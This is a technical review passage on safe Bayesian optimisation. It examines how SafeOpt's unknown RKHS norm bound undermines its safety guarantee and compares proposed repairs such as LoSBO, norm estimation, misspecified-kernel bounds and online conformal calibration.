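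It is also unclear how to derive $B$ from knowledge of the system. The norm has an intuitive meaning, since it penalises high-frequency variation, but Fiedler and colleagues reviewed its known mathematical descriptions and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound in a non-trivial case. For example, an engineer may know a motor's maximum torque, but that does not translate into a bound on the RKHS norm.

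Recent safety theorems still assume a known norm bound. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) dispense with the backup controller that many methods need. When their controller is about to run out of inputs it can certify as safe, it explores to collect more data, and they prove that it can certify an input again before the system leaves the safe region. The proof assumes a known norm bound for each component of the dynamics. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the noise assumption, requiring only that the user can sample from the noise distribution, but it also takes the norm as known.

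### How often SafeOpt breaks its guarantee

Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 random functions built from a squared exponential kernel, each with a known norm of 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings. With a multiplier of 2, the intervals failed to contain the function at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The test was harsh because the readings covered only a quarter of the range on which the researchers checked the intervals, and far from any reading the interval is $\pm 2$, which a function with norm 10 can easily exceed.

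In the more relevant test, the researchers ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function, with 20 rounds per run. They set the threshold slightly below each function's mean, so a substantial part of the range was unsafe. Final performance is the value of the recommended action, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum.

| Algorithm | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
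|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (described below) | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With $B = 2.5$, the average violation rate is below the 1% that the researchers allowed. The guarantee still fails, because the theorem limits the failure probability for each fixed function separately, and the worst of these functions has a 13% chance of an unsafe run.

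The correct norm removed the violations, but SafeOpt then failed to explore at all in almost a third of the runs. With twice the correct norm, it failed in two thirds. A user who doesn't know $B$ therefore cannot just choose a very large number.

Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with the wrong kernel settings. With a Matérn kernel whose length-scale was four times too long, they report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function cannot have a lower violation rate than the average, but either would be far above 1%. When they used a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel, with the correct length-scale, performance barely changed. They suspect that the length-scale matters more than the type of kernel.

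### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

LoSBO ("Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation") is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It uses a GP to decide which action would be most informative but ignores the GP when deciding what is safe. Suppose that the constraint function is $L$-Lipschitz and that no reading is off by more than $E$. After a reading $z_t$ at $x_t$, LoSBO certifies every action $x$ with

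$$z_t - E - L\,d(x_t, x) \ge h.$$

The true value at $x_t$ is at least $z_t - E$, and moving to $x$ lowers it by at most $L\,d(x_t,x)$. If $E$ and $L$ are both correct bounds, every action taken is certain to be safe, and an unsuitable kernel, norm or multiplier can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

In the ten-dose trial with $L = 16$ and $E = 5$, LoSBO stops at 4 mg, because even the highest possible reading there, 69, guarantees only 48 at 5 mg. Repeated readings narrow a GP's interval but do not reduce the allowance $E$. If patients vary a great deal, $E$ might have to be so large that LoSBO could not certify any new dose. The guarantee does not apply to normally distributed noise, because such noise is unbounded.

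LoSBO's lead in the table also reflects the almost exact Lipschitz constant it was given, which no real user would have. The researchers calculated the steepest slope of each test function and added 10%. Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating this constant is about as difficult as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that a safe learner cannot estimate it first, because the readings needed would already have to be safe. They argue, however, that engineers can understand a limit on slope and relate it to what they know about a machine. This is persuasive for a slow heating system but much less so for a controller close to instability, where the slope may be very large.

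Separating safety from the GP also removes the proof that the learner explores its reachable set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore in some contrived problems, although they saw no such case in their experiments. They do not prove a regret bound. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB, which applies the GP-UCB rule inside the same certified set, works in more dimensions because it does not need a grid of actions.

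### Estimating the norm under an extra assumption

Tokmak and colleagues keep the GP intervals and estimate $B$ during learning. In each round, the learner generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and calculates the norm of each. The functions are sums of kernel functions with random centres and coefficients, so they show different ways the true function might continue between and beyond the readings. The estimate of $B$ is one of the larger norms. A rule from scenario optimisation, which uses random samples to guard against uncertainty, determines how many of the largest norms the learner may discard. A neural network trained on similar functions sets a minimum for the estimate as a further precaution, but the theorem does not depend on it.

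With 99% confidence over the random functions, the estimate is high enough with probability at least 90%. When it is, the intervals hold with probability 99%, so the theorem guarantees a safe run with probability $0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.89$. The failure rate can therefore be up to 11%, compared with 1% for SafeOpt with a correct $B$. The 90% could be raised to 99% with the same 1,000 functions, but the learner would have to be more cautious, because it could discard only the two largest norms instead of nearly 80.

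Instead of a known $B$, the theorem assumes that the norms of the random functions and the norm of the true function are drawn independently from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the true function, and that nobody can sample from the process that produced that function. If the true function has a sharper dip than the random functions typically do, the estimate may be too low, and nothing alerts the learner to the error.

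In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for two of them, well within the guarantee. But the test functions were also sums of kernel functions with random centres, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumption is roughly true, not how often real systems satisfy that assumption.

On a test function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices with $B = 1$ and missed the optimum with $B = 25$, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found it. In a second test, control policies trained in six standard simulations, including a lunar lander, were run in altered versions of those simulations, and the algorithms tuned a constant correction to the policies' actions. The new algorithm improved the reward in all six without a safety violation. SafeOpt often acted unsafely when $B$ was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when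 $B$ was large. The new algorithm also tuned two parameters of a real inverted pendulum in 30 rounds, and every trial was safe.

Part of this advantage comes from working locally. The algorithm surrounds each tested action with small cubes and estimates a separate norm in each, so roughness outside a cube does not widen the intervals inside it. It can also use a finer grid inside each cube, which matters in the six- and eight-dimensional simulations. SafeOpt barely explored in those simulations even with a small norm, so the experiments do not separate the benefit of a better norm estimate from the benefit of a finer grid.

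Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm by extrapolation instead of sampling random functions. As the readings get denser, the norm of the function fitted through them rises towards the true norm. For certain kernels, they prove how fast the gap closes if the true function is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires. For example, if the squared norm is 5, then 7, then 8 as the spacing between readings halves each time, the increases also halve, from 2 to 1. Continuing that trend gives a squared norm of 9, so the estimated norm is 3. A second algorithm aims for an upper bound by adding up the estimated remaining increases.

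This method needs noise-free readings spread over the whole range, and taking them has to be safe. That is realistic when engineers want to approximate a controller they can already compute exactly, but not when each reading requires a flight or a patient. The theory covers Matérn kernels but not the squared exponential kernel. Even under these conditions, a finite set of readings may be too small for the trend to hold yet.

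### When the kernel is wrong

A norm bound is useless if the function does not belong to the RKHS. Tokmak and colleagues consider membership a mild assumption because many kernels can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, but Fiedler and colleagues are right to call it a much stricter condition. The approximations can lie in the RKHS when the function does not, and their norms may grow without limit as they get closer to it. A function in the RKHS of one squared exponential kernel may also fall outside that of another with a longer length-scale.

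Shortening the length-scale gives a richer space. In $d$ dimensions, halving the length-scale of a squared exponential kernel keeps every function in the space and multiplies its norm by at most $2^{d/2}$, which is 1.4 in one dimension and 8 in six. In 2019, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used this idea in a learner that gradually shortens the length-scale and raises the norm bound $B$ until the space contains the true function. The regret bound can stay sub-linear if the changes are slow enough, because the early rounds with wrong intervals lose only a limited amount of payoff. This argument doesn't extend to safety in every round, because one early mistake is already a violation. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the method gives no safety guarantee and no way to know when the space has become large enough.

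*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) computes a confidence region for the length-scale and the other kernel settings, then derives an error bound that allows for every value in that region. If the data are compatible with several length-scales, a cautious learner has to allow for the one that leaves the most uncertainty. The bound did better than standard GPs in regression tests. It still depends on the chosen family of kernels, and it assumes that readings from the safe region are a good guide to the length-scale elsewhere. It bounds prediction error, but a regret bound would need further proof.

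A different approach accepts that the kernel is wrong and limits the size of the error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the true function and some function in the RKHS with a bounded norm. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, give the regret bound that Bogunovic and Krause proved in 2021 as

$$\gamma_T\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{\gamma_T}\,\varepsilon\,T,$$

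up to logarithmic factors. The second term is linear in $T$, because a permanent error in the model can cause a permanent loss. It contains $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ because the fit can amplify a small error in one place and carry it to others. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma_T = 30$, the loss is about 0.055 per round.

Maran and Szepesvári split the range into regions and fit each one separately, so errors do not spread as far. Under additional conditions on the kernel, their bound is $\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + \varepsilon T$, which reduces the permanent loss in the example to about 0.01 per round. *Bayesian Optimization on Networks* (2025) extends the 2021 analysis to algorithms that sample functions from the posterior. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) gives a version with a certified limit on the error, but its bound also has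 a linear term.

Fiedler and colleagues warn that the 2021 method may choose unsafe actions. A safe version would have to widen the intervals for $g$ by an allowance for $\varepsilon$ that never shrinks. The learner could then never certify actions very close to the threshold, so at best its regret would be sub-linear against a benchmark with a margin. Setting the allowance would also require knowing $\varepsilon$, which is as hard to establish from readings as $B$, because a hidden dip increases both.

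Changing to a neural network does not avoid the problem. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (Oliveira, 2026) proves sub-linear regret for models whose parameters enter nonlinearly. In each round, the learner retrains the model from a new random starting point, with a penalty for moving far from that point, and takes the action with the highest prediction. The randomness makes it explore. The theorem assumes a finite list of actions, a single best action, suitable random starting points, and some parameter setting that reproduces the true function exactly. This last assumption replaces the assumption that the function belongs to a chosen RKHS. The theorem does not include a safety constraint.

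### Controlling the rate of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) starts from the difficulty of choosing $B$. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* lets the user set a target $\alpha$ for the fraction of unsafe rounds and calibrates the intervals from the outcomes. The usual rule for online conformal calibration changes the multiplier $b_t$ after every round:

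$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta\,(v_t - \alpha),$$

where $v_t$ is 1 if the action was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. Adding up all the changes gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = \alpha T + \frac{b_{T+1} - b_1}{\eta}.$$

If the multiplier cannot rise indefinitely, the fraction of unsafe rounds approaches $\alpha$ or less. For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.5$, the multiplier starts at 2, and the learner returns to a known safe action whenever the multiplier reaches 10. Over 1,000 rounds, there can be about 26 violations, 10 from the target and 16 from calibration. Over 100,000 rounds, there can be about 1,016.

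This calculation needs no kernel, norm or Lipschitz constant, only a safe action to fall back on and measurements accurate enough to reveal violations. But the learner corrects its intervals by making unsafe choices. Even with $\alpha = 0$, when the multiplier never falls, the example allows about 16 violations before the learner stops exploring. The rule also counts slight and severe violations equally, and it does not bound regret.

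### What can be checked, and which repairs bound regret

Noise is the easiest input to check. If it is normally distributed, 100 readings at one seed action are enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 14%, with 95% confidence. Those readings don't show whether the noise is larger at other actions or whether occasional readings are far off, so the user has to judge both from knowledge of the sensor or the patients.

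For the other inputs, data can only expose an error. Two accurate readings refute a Lipschitz constant if the slope between them exceeds it, and a posterior mean fitted to noise-free readings refutes $B = 2$ if its norm is 3. Data can also make a long length-scale implausible. But no set of safe readings can confirm that the function stays equally well behaved outside the certified set, and the reading that exposes the error may come from an unsafe action. The justification therefore has to come from physics or biology, such as a known limit on how fast a temperature can change. Such knowledge can justify a bound on a slope much more easily than a bound on an RKHS norm.

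None of the repairs comes with a proof of both every-round safety and sub-linear regret:

| Repair | What the user must still assume | Safety | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope limit instead of norm | Lipschitz constant, largest noise, seed set | Every round, with certainty | None |
| Norm from random functions | Kernel; true norm typical of the random functions | Every round, with a stated probability | None |
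| Norm by extrapolation | Noise-free safe readings, extra smoothness | Only if the estimate is high enough | None |
| Shrinking length-scales | Family of kernels | None | Sub-linear, without a constraint |
| Confidence region for kernel settings | Family of kernels; data that identify the settings | Through an error bound on $g$ | None |
| Allowance for a wrong kernel | Largest model error $\varepsilon$ | None in the 2021 method | Contains a term linear in $T$ |
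| Nonlinear parametric model | A parameter setting that matches the true function | None | Sub-linear, for a finite list of actions |
| Online conformal calibration | Safe fallback, visible violations | Rate of violations only | None |

Estimating the norm looks like the most promising way to combine the two guarantees. M-SafeOpt's regret proof requires confidence intervals that hold and multipliers that do not grow too fast, so a regret bound should follow whenever the norm estimate is high enough and stays bounded. Tokmak and colleagues leave regret bounds to future work, and their algorithm still uses one function for both payoff and constraint.
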